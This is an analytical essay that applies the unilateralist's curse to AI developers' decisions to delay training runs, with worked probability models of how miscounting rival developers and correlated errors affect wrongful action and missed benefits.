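# How uncertainty about the number of capable AI developers affects decisions to hold back

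## Why does a developer's caution depend on how many others could act?

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can alone take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgment of whether the step would do good. Judgments vary, so in a large enough group at least one actor will probably think a harmful step worthwhile, and that actor can take it without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the problem and a remedy, which is for each actor to be more cautious the more others could act. To apply it, an actor needs some idea of how many others could act, which is hard to determine for the companies and states that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

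On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a more capable generation of AI models by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

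Anthropic's delay did not bind any other developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In a passage of the essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Google and Meta had each released a new top-end model in the same week of October, as thezvi noted in the newsletter *AI #190*. Some employees were also worried. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and some staff want to stop training new models entirely, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

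Each developer has to judge whether the next round of training would do more good than harm, and honest people can disagree. Amodei expects enormous benefits and serious risks, and he thinks a full halt is neither feasible nor desirable. But if one developer waits and another trains, the training still happens. He concludes that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. Adam Gleave made a similar point to safety researchers in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, saying that people are only as safe as the least safe model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), one of the few recent papers to apply the unilateralist's curse to AI development by name, describes "the least cautious actor determining the outcome".

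("Few" is a guess, not based on a survey of the literature, and the point does not depend on it.) The unilateralist's curse does not require the "least cautious" actor to be reckless. The actor whose decision determines the outcome may be as careful and public-spirited as the others, but have made the most optimistic mistake.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Bostrom and colleagues model the situation with a few quantities. A step has a true value V for the common good, which is positive if the step is good and negative if it is harmful. Any of N capable actors, including the one who is deciding, could take the step without anyone else's consent. None of them knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than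 x.

Suppose V is negative. An actor rightly holds back as long as its error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which means no larger than −V, and the probability of that is F(−V). The harmful step stays untaken only if all N actors hold back. Because the errors are independent the probabilities multiply, to F(−V)^N. The probability of wrongful action, in which at least one actor takes the harmful step, is what remains:

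1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and V is −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor then takes the harmful step 15.9% of the time, and at least one of two actors does so 29.2% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues say the probability passes 50% at four actors, but it is 49.9% at four and 57.8% at five. In one of their illustrations, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decline. On the same assumptions, at least one of twenty actors would take a harmful step 96.8% of the time.

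In this model, the highest estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to rise as the group grows even though no actor is biased. Errors are as likely to be low as high, and the average of all the estimates tends to get closer to the truth with more actors. Among four actors, the largest error averages about 1.03, just enough to make a step worth −1 look harmless.

Shared optimism would make things worse, but it is a separate problem that can mislead even a lone actor. Shared pessimism would help for a while. However, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that the risk still grows with N as long as large enough errors remain possible. The risk would stay at zero only if errors had a maximum size and V lay beyond it.

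Having more actors also makes the group less likely to miss a benefit. When V is positive, that happens only if every actor wrongly holds back. At V = +1, the chance of this is 15.9% with one actor and 0.06% with four. Telling every actor to be as cautious as possible would remove this advantage, so the question is how much extra caution to add.

### Judging the step as if one were decisive

Auction theory offers an answer, because bidders face a related problem. Several people bid for a good of uncertain value, each based on a private estimate, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. A rational bidder guards against it by bidding lower, at what the good would be worth *given that this bid wins*.

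The equivalent for a developer is to judge the step as if its own choice settled the outcome, which happens only when nobody else takes the step. If another developer is going to train the model anyway, then in this simple setting one more decision to train changes nothing, so the choice matters only if all the others hold back. If the others are competent and want the same thing, their holding back is evidence that their estimates of the step's value were low. A developer can take that evidence into account before seeing what the others do, and without speaking to them.

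The calculation uses Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose every actor takes the step only when its estimate of the step's value exceeds some threshold T. An actor whose estimate is exactly T should weight each possible value V by the product of three things: how plausible V was beforehand, how likely V was to produce the actor's own estimate, and the probability that all N − 1 others would fall short of the threshold, which is F(T − V)^(N−1). T is the break-even point if the expected value under those weights is zero. Because the number of actors appears in the exponent, supposing that all the others declined lowers the expected value more when there are more of them.

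Bostrom and colleagues compute the best threshold for a case in which V and the errors both come from standard normal distributions. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. A lone actor's threshold would be 0.

With two actors, an actor that receives an estimate of 0.54 should first expect a true value of half that, 0.27, because the prior and the estimate are equally informative here. It then supposes that the other actor's estimate was below 0.54, which lowers the expected value to zero. The actor is therefore indifferent at 0.54 and should hold back at any lower estimate. With four actors, an estimate of 1 implies an expected value of 0.5, which falls to zero when the actor supposes that the other three estimates were below 1.

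The thresholds greatly affect both kinds of mistake. The model gives the percentages below when a harmful step is worth −1 and a good step is worth +1.

| Number of actors | Threshold | Wrongful action (V = −1) | Missed benefit (V = +1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2, each acting on its own estimate | 0 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 2, with the correction | 0.54 | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4, each acting on its own estimate | 0 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
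| 4, with the correction | 1 | 8.8% | 6.3% |

An actor can correct for the fact that others could also take a step by being more cautious. This correction makes the group miss some good steps but avoid many more bad ones. Four actors who apply it miss fewer good steps and take fewer bad ones than one actor alone, because they have four estimates between them. The higher threshold lets the group benefit from all four estimates even though nobody shares them.

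This result holds only if the actors all know how V and the errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out such a calculation, and add that the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number. A laboratory therefore cannot use the figures 0.54 and 1 to decide how much safety evidence to demand before a training run. The direction of the adjustment still applies, as does the finding that it is already large with two or four actors.

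### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule, the principle of conformity. When an actor motivated by the common good finds that others could take the same step alone, it should reduce its own likelihood of taking that step to a level that could be expected to remove the unilateralist's curse. Actors can do this in three ways. They can deliberate together, pooling their data and arguments to try to reach agreement. Each can adjust its belief, as in the calculation above. Or an actor can keep its belief but defer in action, for instance to a law or a vote, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The last two are forms of deference, in which an actor gives others' judgment weight over its own.

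The principle also applies when any one actor can *block* something good. The most pessimistic signatory can block a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. An agreement among developers to suspend training would have the same weakness if it lapsed as soon as one of them refused to join.

One objection is that much of what people now count as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones. They also allow that societies may have been so biased against acting alone that the curse usefully offset the bias. In the earlier version, they concede that where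 such a bias persists, removing the curse by itself could leave a group worse off.

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks existing institutions often already guard against the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, and lists small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He believes future AI fits all three descriptions. This still seems reasonably accurate a decade later. American companies had signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves in September 2026, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

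### What the model assumes about the actors

The model assumes that all the actors share a goal and disagree only about whether the step serves it. But AI developers also want revenue and prestige, and states want military advantage. If a company trains an AI system because it expects to profit, even though it suspects the public will lose, its decision does not come from an estimation error, so correcting for such errors gives it no reason to stop. Mixed motives also make a rival's restraint weaker evidence about whether the step is safe, because the rival may be holding back for lack of money or chips.

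The model also makes the strong assumption that developers' errors are independent. Developers that rely on the same published research and safety tests are likely to share some blind spots. If all their errors were identical, four developers would behave like one, and the risk at V = −1 would stay at 15.9% however many there were. If their errors were partly shared, the risk would fall between that figure and the risk with independent errors. Ten such developers might then need less correction than ten independent ones, but the shared part of their error would remain, and deferring to one another would not reveal it.

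The step must also have the same value, V, whoever takes it. Amodei rejects something close to this when he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully a developer trains and tests its models. If he is right, V differs from one developer to another. His view is reasonable, but it is also convenient, because any developer can tell itself that the step is safer if it is the one to act.

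An actor can apply the threshold without communicating with the others or knowing who they are, but it has to estimate how many there are, because the threshold's exponent depends on that number. Bostrom and colleagues write that conditioning on being decisive "typically requires knowing or estimating the number of other agents". One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had to guess. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments and could release the same information. He kept silent at first, but told colleagues after war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

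The paper has no worked solution for an actor in Rotblat's position. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors will be uncertain about the number of others. They say that their equation could include this uncertainty, but that doing so would require "a far more complex model that needs several priors", which they do not build.

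## What happens when developers get the count wrong?

The effect of a wrong count is easier to calculate if each actor's evidence can point only one of two ways. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models the unilateralist's curse this way, using mathematics from the study of juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examined how strategic jurors vote when a conviction must be unanimous, so that one juror can prevent it, much as one developer can end everyone's restraint by training a model. The paper found that the unanimity rule can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

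### How often to act on a favourable signal

Suppose that N capable actors could each start a training run above a given level of capability, and that the run is as likely to be good as harmful. Each actor receives a favourable or unfavourable private signal, such as the result of its own safety tests. Each signal is right with probability q, and the actors' errors are independent. The actors all want the same outcome, decide at the same time and do not communicate. For now, missing the benefit of a good run is as bad as starting a harmful one.

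If every actor with a favourable signal went ahead, at least one of twenty actors with q = 0.75 would take a harmful step 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^20).

The post shows that rational actors would not all behave like this. Suppose one actor has a favourable signal and expects the others to follow theirs. It judges the step as if it were decisive, which means that the other N − 1 signals must all have been unfavourable. Its own favourable signal cancels one of them, which leaves N − 2 pointing to harm. The probability that the step is good is then

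1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))^(N−2))

For q = 0.75 that is 3.6% with five actors, and about one in 387 million with twenty. The actor should hold back.

But the others can reason in the same way. If all of them hold back whatever their signals are, their restraint carries no information. The actor is left with its own signal, which makes the step 75% likely to be good, so it should act. Neither rule is stable when everyone follows it. The post's solution is for an actor with a favourable signal to take the step with some probability s, and for an actor with an unfavourable signal never to take it. (There are other solutions, but this is the natural one for actors who cannot agree on different roles.)

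At the right value of s, a decisive actor with a favourable signal is indifferent between acting and holding back. If the step is good, each of the others receives a favourable signal with probability q and acts on it with probability s, so it holds back with probability 1 − qs. If the step is harmful, it holds back with probability 1 − (1 − q)s. The two possibilities balance when

q(1 − qs)^(N−1) = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)s)^(N−1)

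The left side is the weight of the evidence that the step is good, and the right side is the weight of the evidence that it is harmful. Dividing one by the other and taking the (N−1)th root gives

(1 − qs) / (1 − (1 − q)s) = k, where k = ((1 − q)/q)^(1/(N−1))

and solving for s gives

s = (1 − k) / (q − k(1 − q))

For q = 0.75, s is 0.43 with five actors, 0.11 with twenty and 0.027 with eighty. In the post's example, fifteen actors should each act on a favourable signal about 15% of the time. Except in very small groups, s is roughly 2.2/N, so an actor that doubles its estimate of N should be about half as likely to act on a favourable signal.

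A developer is unlikely to decide on a training run at random, but the probability can represent how demanding it is. A developer that acted only on its strongest results would still do better than one that picked among favourable results at random. This is one reason why groups do worse in this model than in the one Bostrom and colleagues use, which has normally distributed errors and in which four actors who apply the correction do better than one. Here, a lone actor that follows its signal is wrong 25% of the time, while a large group that counts itself correctly is wrong about 31% of the time on average. The group takes 42% of harmful steps and misses 19% of good ones, and those rates barely change as N grows further.

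The post concludes that Bostrom and colleagues may have been too optimistic in writing that "the unilateralist curse is lifted" among rational actors. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the phrase refers to actors who already share the same estimate. But the calculation does show that knowing the correct count is not enough to prevent many errors.

### Twenty actors who miscount

The post does not examine what happens when actors use the wrong value of N, the number of capable actors. Unless a source is named, the figures from here on are new calculations from the post's formula. In these calculations, the true N is twenty, each actor has a signal that is right 75% of the time, and all actors hold the same belief about N. The average error is the mean of the two error rates and equals the probability that the group gets the decision wrong.

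| Count that all twenty actors believe | Probability of acting on a favourable signal (s) | Wrongful action | Missed benefit | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.43 | 90% | under 0.1% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 67% | 3% | 0.35 |
| 20 (correct) | 0.11 | 43% | 18% | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.055 | 24% | 43% | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.027 | 13% | 66% | 0.39 |

A wrong count changes the kind of mistake much more than the number of mistakes. If twenty actors believe there are only ten of them, the average error rises only from 0.30 to 0.35, but wrongful action rises from 43% to 67%. Someone who cares equally about both kinds of mistake could tolerate a count that is wrong by a factor of two, but someone who mainly fears the harmful training run could not.

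Undercounting also raises the average error more than overcounting by the same factor. When all actors believe there are five of them, the group takes over 99.9% of good steps and 90% of harmful ones, so their signals hardly affect the outcome. When all believe there are eighty, the group takes 34% of good steps and 13% of harmful ones, so the signals still help separate the two. Undercounting remains worse when signals are less or more accurate. At 60% accuracy, the average error rises from 0.42 to 0.49 if all believe there are five and to 0.46 if all believe there are eighty. At 90% accuracy, it rises from 0.16 to 0.32 and 0.30, respectively.

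Because s is close to 2.2/N, the outcome depends mostly on the ratio between the true number of actors and the number they believe there are. A hundred actors who believe there are twenty-five make roughly the same mistakes as twenty who believe there are five. So an error of two or three actors matters a great deal when the true number is small and very little when it is large.

Overcounting is also easier to repair, because any actor can take the step alone, so one well-informed actor is enough. Suppose there are twenty actors, and nineteen of them believe there are eighty. The twentieth knows the true count and what the others believe. It should act on any favourable signal, because the others are so reluctant that their restraint is only weak evidence against acting. If it does, the average error falls from 0.39 to 0.26, which is lower than if all twenty had counted correctly.

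If the other nineteen believe there are five actors, the informed actor should never take the step, because if all the others held back, that would be overwhelming evidence that the step is harmful. But the informed actor's restraint lowers the average error only from 0.45 to 0.44, since the others still act. Most of the group has to change its behaviour to correct the effects of an undercount.

It would be dangerous for developers to go ahead whenever they think their rivals are too timid. Going ahead corrects for the rivals' caution if one developer does it. But if five of the twenty each believe that they alone have noticed the others' excessive caution, the average error returns to 0.39 and wrongful action rises from 13% to 79%.

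### When the counts differ

Developers will probably make different guesses. One might count only the companies that have released a leading model, and another might add state programmes and companies that could catch up within a year. If ten of the twenty believe there are five capable actors and the other ten believe there are eighty, they take a harmful step 70% of the time and miss a good one about 2% of the time, for an average error of 0.36.

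The group's behavior depends on its members' average willingness to act, and each developer's willingness is roughly inversely proportional to the number of developers it believes there are. A group with mixed beliefs therefore behaves much as if everyone believed the harmonic mean of those numbers (the number whose reciprocal is the average of their reciprocals). For 5 and 80, the harmonic mean is about 9.4. The ordinary average, 42.5, is a poor guide to the group's behavior because it is more than twice the true count and so implies too much caution. If all twenty developers had believed 42 or 43, wrongful action would have been about 23%.

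The harmonic mean gives low guesses a lot of influence. One actor that believes there are five actors is about as willing to act as sixteen actors combined that believe there are eighty. Even guesses that are right on average lead to too much action. If ten actors believe there are five and ten believe there are thirty-five, the average is the correct twenty, but the rate of wrongful action is 73% instead of 43%. For the group to behave as it should, the high guesses have to be much further from the truth than the low ones. For example, the error rates are very close to the right ones when ten actors believe there are twelve and ten believe there are sixty.

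So disagreement about the count pushes the group towards action even when nobody's guess is biased, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. (The actors in these examples are sure of their counts. What an actor should do if it has a probability distribution over the count is a separate question.)

The effect is larger if the actors who are optimistic about the step also hold low counts. A developer might, for instance, be so impressed by its own technical lead that it both trusts its safety tests and doubts that anyone else could train a comparable model. Only actors with favourable signals ever take the step, so only their counts affect the outcome. If everyone with a favourable signal believes there are five actors and everyone with an unfavourable signal believes there are eighty, the chance of wrongful action is 90%, the same as if all twenty believed there were five. Yet when the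 step is harmful, about fifteen of the twenty have unfavourable signals and hold the higher count, so a survey would find an average belief of about 61 and the group would appear very cautious.

A weaker connection between signals and counts also makes wrongful action more likely. If three quarters of those with favourable signals believe there are five actors and the rest believe eighty, wrongful action occurs 82% of the time, compared with about 70% when counts and signals are unrelated. If the connection were reversed, so that those with favourable signals believed there were eighty actors, wrongful action would fall to 13%, but the group would miss 66% of good steps.

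### Why one actor's mistake can be harmless

Suppose nineteen of the twenty actors count correctly, but the other ignores the curse and takes the step whenever its own signal is favourable. Wrongful action rises from 43% to 56%, and missed benefit falls from 18% to 5%. The average error stays at 0.30 because the harm from the extra bad steps exactly equals the gain from the extra good ones.

The same thing happens if the one actor never takes the step. Wrongful action falls to 41%, missed benefit rises to 20%, and the average error is again 0.30.

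*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves a general result that explains this. The result applies to actors who have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. Because they are identical, they all arrive at the same strategy, which may include acting with some probability. If this is the best strategy they could share, it is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning no actor can improve the outcome by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

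The proof starts with very small changes to the shared strategy. Because the actors are interchangeable, such a change by one actor has one nth of the effect of the same change by all n. If the shared strategy is the best one available, a small change by all of them cannot help, so a small change by one cannot help either. The same is true of large changes, because the expected outcome is linear in one actor's probabilities while the others' strategies stay fixed. Each extra percentage point has the same effect as the last, so if a small change brings no improvement, a large one in the same direction brings none.

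A corollary covers actors who respond to some evidence with a probability strictly between zero and one. By the theorem, neither raising nor lowering that probability can improve the expected outcome. But the effect is linear, so if moving the probability one way made the outcome worse, moving it the other way would make it better. The effect must therefore be zero, and a single actor can change all its probabilities of this kind, by any amount, without affecting the expected outcome.

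McLennan (1998) had already shown something similar for elections in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, using the fact that voters share a common interest. Whenever honest voting makes a group decide better than any member would alone, some equilibria among strategic voters do too.

The corollary also resolves a reader's objection to the post. Someone betting on draws from a jar of 51 red balls and 49 blue ones should always bet on red, not mix the bets in proportion, so the reader asked why an actor with a favourable signal should act only some of the time. The reader is right that randomising gains a single actor nothing, since acting on every favourable signal would give the same expected outcome. But that holds only while the others keep to the shared strategy, and they are equally free to depart from it.

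| Actors who ignore the curse, out of twenty | Wrongful action | Missed benefit | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 43% | 18% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 56% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 66% | 1% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 84% | under 0.1% | 0.42 |
| 20 | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 0.50 |

Once one actor ignores the curse and follows every favourable signal, the group already takes nearly all the good steps. A second actor who does the same can add few good steps but still adds many harmful ones. When everyone miscounts in the same direction, each actor's mistake therefore makes the others' mistakes more harmful. This makes a published estimate that is too low and that everybody uses more worrying than a single developer with an unusual method of counting.

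The corollary's reassurance about a single actor applies only to the average error, and wrongful action still rose by 13 percentage points. It also assumes that the actor never acts on an unfavourable signal, as under the shared strategy, and changes only how often it acts on a favourable one. If one of the twenty takes the step whatever its signal is, the rate of wrongful action is 100% and the average error is 0.50.

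Armstrong's theorem also does not show that identical strategies are best. He remarks that actors with different roles could plausibly do better, and in this model they can. If one actor follows its signal and the other nineteen never act, the average error is 0.25. But actors who cannot communicate have no obvious way to decide which of them should follow its signal.

### When harm costs more than a missed benefit

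So far a wrongful action has been exactly as bad as a missed benefit. People who worry about advanced AI usually think that a harmful training run or release could be much worse than a delay. Let c be the cost of a wrongful action divided by the cost of a missed benefit. The formula for s stays the same, with

k = (c(1 − q)/q)^(1/(N−1))

With q = 0.75, twenty actors and c = 2, the right value of s falls from 0.11 to 0.04. Wrongful action is then 19% and missed benefit is 53%.

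At this ratio, undercounting is much worse than overcounting. If a missed benefit counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful action as a loss of 2, the average loss is 0.45 when all twenty developers have the right count. It rises to only 0.48 if they all believe there are eighty developers, but to 0.64 if they all believe there are five. Banning the step would bring an average loss of 0.50, because half of all steps are good and the group would miss every one of them. A group that undercounts by a factor of four would therefore do better to give up the step, even though each member thinks it has already made a suitable correction.

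When the cost-to-benefit ratio c reaches 3, k equals 1 and s is zero. Above 3, nobody should act on one such signal, however many others could act. Even a lone actor should hold back, because a favourable signal leaves a 25% chance of harm, and 25% of a cost greater than 3 outweighs 75% of a benefit of 1. If others could also act, assuming that they all held back can only make the step look worse.

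The limiting ratio is q/(1 − q), the odds that the signal is right. It is 1.5 for a signal that is right 60% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. These figures assume that the step was as likely to be good as harmful before the signal; if it was probably good, the limit is higher. A developer can compare this limit with how much worse it thinks a wrongful release would be than a missed benefit before counting its rivals. If it thinks a wrongful release would be a hundred times as bad, a safety test that is right 99% of the time does not justify the release, however many rivals it has.

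An actor can sometimes justify restraint without a count, but it can justify following its own favourable signal only if it knows that the group is small. Each actor should follow every favourable signal if a missed benefit is bad enough compared with a wrongful action, but how bad it must be depends on the count. With q = 0.75 and five actors, it must be at least 27 times as bad, and this requirement triples with each further actor. The post gives an example with three actors whose signals are right 60% of the time and who should act if the step has more than a 10% chance of being good. A decisive actor with a favourable signal should put that chance at 40%. (The post gives about 23%, which seems to be a slip but is also above 10%.) It should therefore act even though it thinks the step is probably harmful.

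Above the limiting ratio, a single actor's mistake is no longer harmless, because the corollary covers only actors who should act with a probability strictly between zero and one, and here the right probability is zero. At c = 10, the average loss is 0.50 if every actor holds back and 1.38 if one follows its own signal while the others hold back. The number of capable actors no longer affects what each one should do, but it still affects the outcome, because a larger group is more likely to include an actor that ignores the rule.

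Restraint above the limit also wastes evidence. If twelve of the twenty signals were favourable and eight unfavourable, an actor that could see them all would put the odds that the step was good at 81 to 1, but no actor would have grounds to take it on its own evidence alone.

### When actors share their errors

All of these figures assume independent errors. Without that assumption, the right value of s changes, and so does the answer to which kind of miscount is worse. Armstrong's theorem still holds, because its proof requires interchangeable actors but not independent evidence. Another reader of the post therefore overstated the problem a little in remarking that the whole analysis "goes out the window" without independence.

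If all twenty actors always receive the same signal, they know no more than one actor does, and their average error cannot fall below 0.25. A decisive actor should act on every favourable signal, because it already knows what signal the others received and learns nothing from their restraint. If all twenty believe there are five actors and apply the formula for independent errors, someone almost certainly acts whenever the shared signal is favourable, so undercounting leaves the average error at its minimum of 0.25. If all believe there are eighty, the group acts on only 43% of favourable signals, and the average error rises to 0.39.

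Suppose the actors' errors are partly shared, so that with probability r they all receive the same signal and otherwise their signals are independent. The correlation between any two actors' errors is then r. When r is below about 0.27, it is worse for all twenty actors to believe there are five of them than to believe there are eighty, and above that it is worse to believe there are eighty. At r = 0.5, the average error is 0.35 if they all believe five and 0.39 if they all believe eighty. The best shared value of s is then about 0.135, the same as for sixteen independent actors. Sharing half of their errors therefore makes little difference to how cautious the twenty should be, even though it reverses which miscount is worse. Other patterns of correlation would give different numbers.

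It is hard to say what r is for companies judging a training run. Measurements do exist for AI models, and they are relevant if developers ask their models to help interpret safety evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each from a different company. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, which is mostly below the point where overcounting becomes the worse mistake.

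The two ranges are not quite comparable with r or with each other. Spiro defines a model's error as the probability it gave minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, although they would share only a lack of knowledge, not a misconception. The human figures also come from a different study. The models are older ones, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that better models are more independent. On one large set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors.

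Agreement between such models can therefore be misleading. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of exam-style legal questions in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models might agree more or less when judging the risks of a new AI system, but fifteen favourable assessments from similar models would still be much weaker evidence than fifteen independent ones.

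Spiro also compared forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus before and after ChatGPT became available, to see whether people had absorbed the models' errors. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected as people learned what was going to happen. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and the site attracts unusually skilled forecasters. The result is therefore weak evidence that developers' judgments would stay independent.

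A developer might reasonably treat twenty rivals who use similar tests as sixteen, or fewer. It would then have to estimate r as well as N. If it overestimates how much the others share its errors, it will be too willing to act, just as if it had undercounted them.

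## What should a developer do if it can only guess the count?

A developer that does not know how many others could take a step can still list the possible numbers and give each one a probability. The step is again a training run above a given level of capability. The two-signal model simplifies the rest of the calculation. In this model, q is the accuracy of each actor's tests and s is the probability of acting on a favourable result. Figures below without a named source are new calculations from this model, with q = 0.75, independent errors and both kinds of mistake treated as equally bad.

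Let w(n) be the probability that there are n capable actors, including the developer itself. For a known n, the right s balances the chance that the step is good and everyone else holds back against the chance that it is harmful and everyone else holds back. If the developer does not know n, it can take the difference between the two chances for each possible n, multiply it by w(n), and add up the results. The right s makes the total zero:

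sum over n of w(n) × [q(1 − qs)^(n−1) − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)s)^(n−1)] = 0

The developer does better by acting on its favourable result if the total is above zero, and by holding back if it is below zero. This assumes that all capable actors have the same beliefs about n and use the same s.

### Why the average count misleads

Suppose a developer gives even odds to there being five capable actors or twenty, perhaps because it does not know whether a cheaper training method has spread beyond the leading companies. The average is 12.5, and the formula for a known count would turn that into s = 0.17. The condition above gives s = 0.36, so the developer should be about twice as willing to act as the average suggests. (It would use 0.43 if it were sure of five and 0.11 if it were sure of twenty.)

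Using the average leaves out what the developer learns by supposing that it is decisive, meaning that nobody else will act. At s = 0.36, four other actors all hold back 38% of the time, and nineteen do so 4% of the time. The developer should therefore raise its probability of five actors from 50% to 90%, which lowers the expected count from 12.5 to about 6.5. The step is then 55% likely to be good if there are five actors and 4% likely if there are twenty. Weighted at 90% and 10%, these come to 50%, the break-even point.

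If there are twenty actors, somebody else will probably take the step anyway, so the developer's choice matters mostly if there are five. Even odds on five or ten actors give s = 0.34, but even odds on five or eighty give 0.43, the same as being sure of five. Once the larger number is large enough, the developer can ignore it, because its choice would almost never matter in that case.

The effect is weaker when harm is weighted more heavily. If a wrongful action is twice as bad as a missed benefit, equal odds of five or twenty developers give s = 0.085, while the average count gives s = 0.068. Developers are then so reluctant to act that even nineteen others would often all hold back, so their restraint is weaker evidence of how many there are.

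Some uncertainty about the count hardly matters. Suppose that a thousand organisations each have a 1.9% chance of being capable, independently of one another. The number of capable actors then very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of events when many independent events are each unlikely. A capable actor expects about nineteen others, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If λ is the expected number of others, the chance that they all hold back is e^(−λqs) when the step is good and e^(−λ(1−q)s) when it is harmful. The condition then has a simple solution:

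s = ln(q/(1 − q)) / ((2q − 1)λ)

For q = 0.75, s is 2.2/λ, where λ is the expected number of other developers, or 1 if λ is below 2.2. With nineteen expected others, s is 0.116, compared with 0.109 for a known count of twenty. The two are close because a developer that assumes its choice is decisive lowers its estimate of the number of others only from nineteen to about eighteen, and so has little to correct for.

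A developer should therefore ask where its uncertainty comes from. If it has unrelated doubts about many organisations, the errors tend to cancel and an average is good enough. But a single unknown, such as a leaked method, a fall in chip prices or a change in export rules, could make many organisations capable at once. Its estimate is then more like "five or twenty" than "twenty, give or take four".

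### What a developer learns from being capable

The even odds so far were those of a developer that had already considered everything it knew, including that it could take the step itself. An outsider might also consider counts of five and twenty equally likely, but a capable developer should not simply adopt the outsider's odds.

*Random-Player Games* (Milchtaich, 2004) gives the example of a game that has either one player or a million identical players, with equal probability. A standard way of modelling the players' information implies that each player should assign a 50% chance to there being other players. Milchtaich calls this wrong, because from any single player's point of view the odds are a million to one that it is not alone. The mistake comes from giving each player beliefs in every possible state of the world, even the states in which that player is not in the game.

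The same reasoning applies to developers if chance decides which of them are capable. If either five or twenty of a hundred organisations can carry out the training run, and each is equally likely to be among them, an organisation has a 5% chance of being capable if the count is five and a 20% chance if it is twenty. Discovering that it is capable is therefore four times as likely if the count is twenty. Where an outsider gives the two counts equal probability, a capable organisation gives 20% to five and 80% to twenty, and s falls from 0.36 to 0.17. In general, a capable organisation's probability for each count is proportional to the outsider's probability multiplied by the count. Joseph Rotblat's guess in 1939 was a less formal inference of this kind.

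A planner choosing one s for all the organisations, before anyone knows which of them are capable, should make the same adjustment, so it doesn't depend on a single developer's perspective. A small increase in s changes the behaviour of twenty actors in one case and five in the other, so the planner has to give the larger group four times the weight. With an outsider's even odds on the two cases, s = 0.17 leads to a wrongful action 39% of the time and an average error of 0.34, compared with 62% and 0.36 for s = 0.36.

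The table compares the three ways of using even odds.

| Possible counts | s from the average count | s when the odds already allow for the developer's own capability | s when the odds are an outsider's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 or 10 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 5 or 20 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 5 or 80 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.03 or 0.43 |

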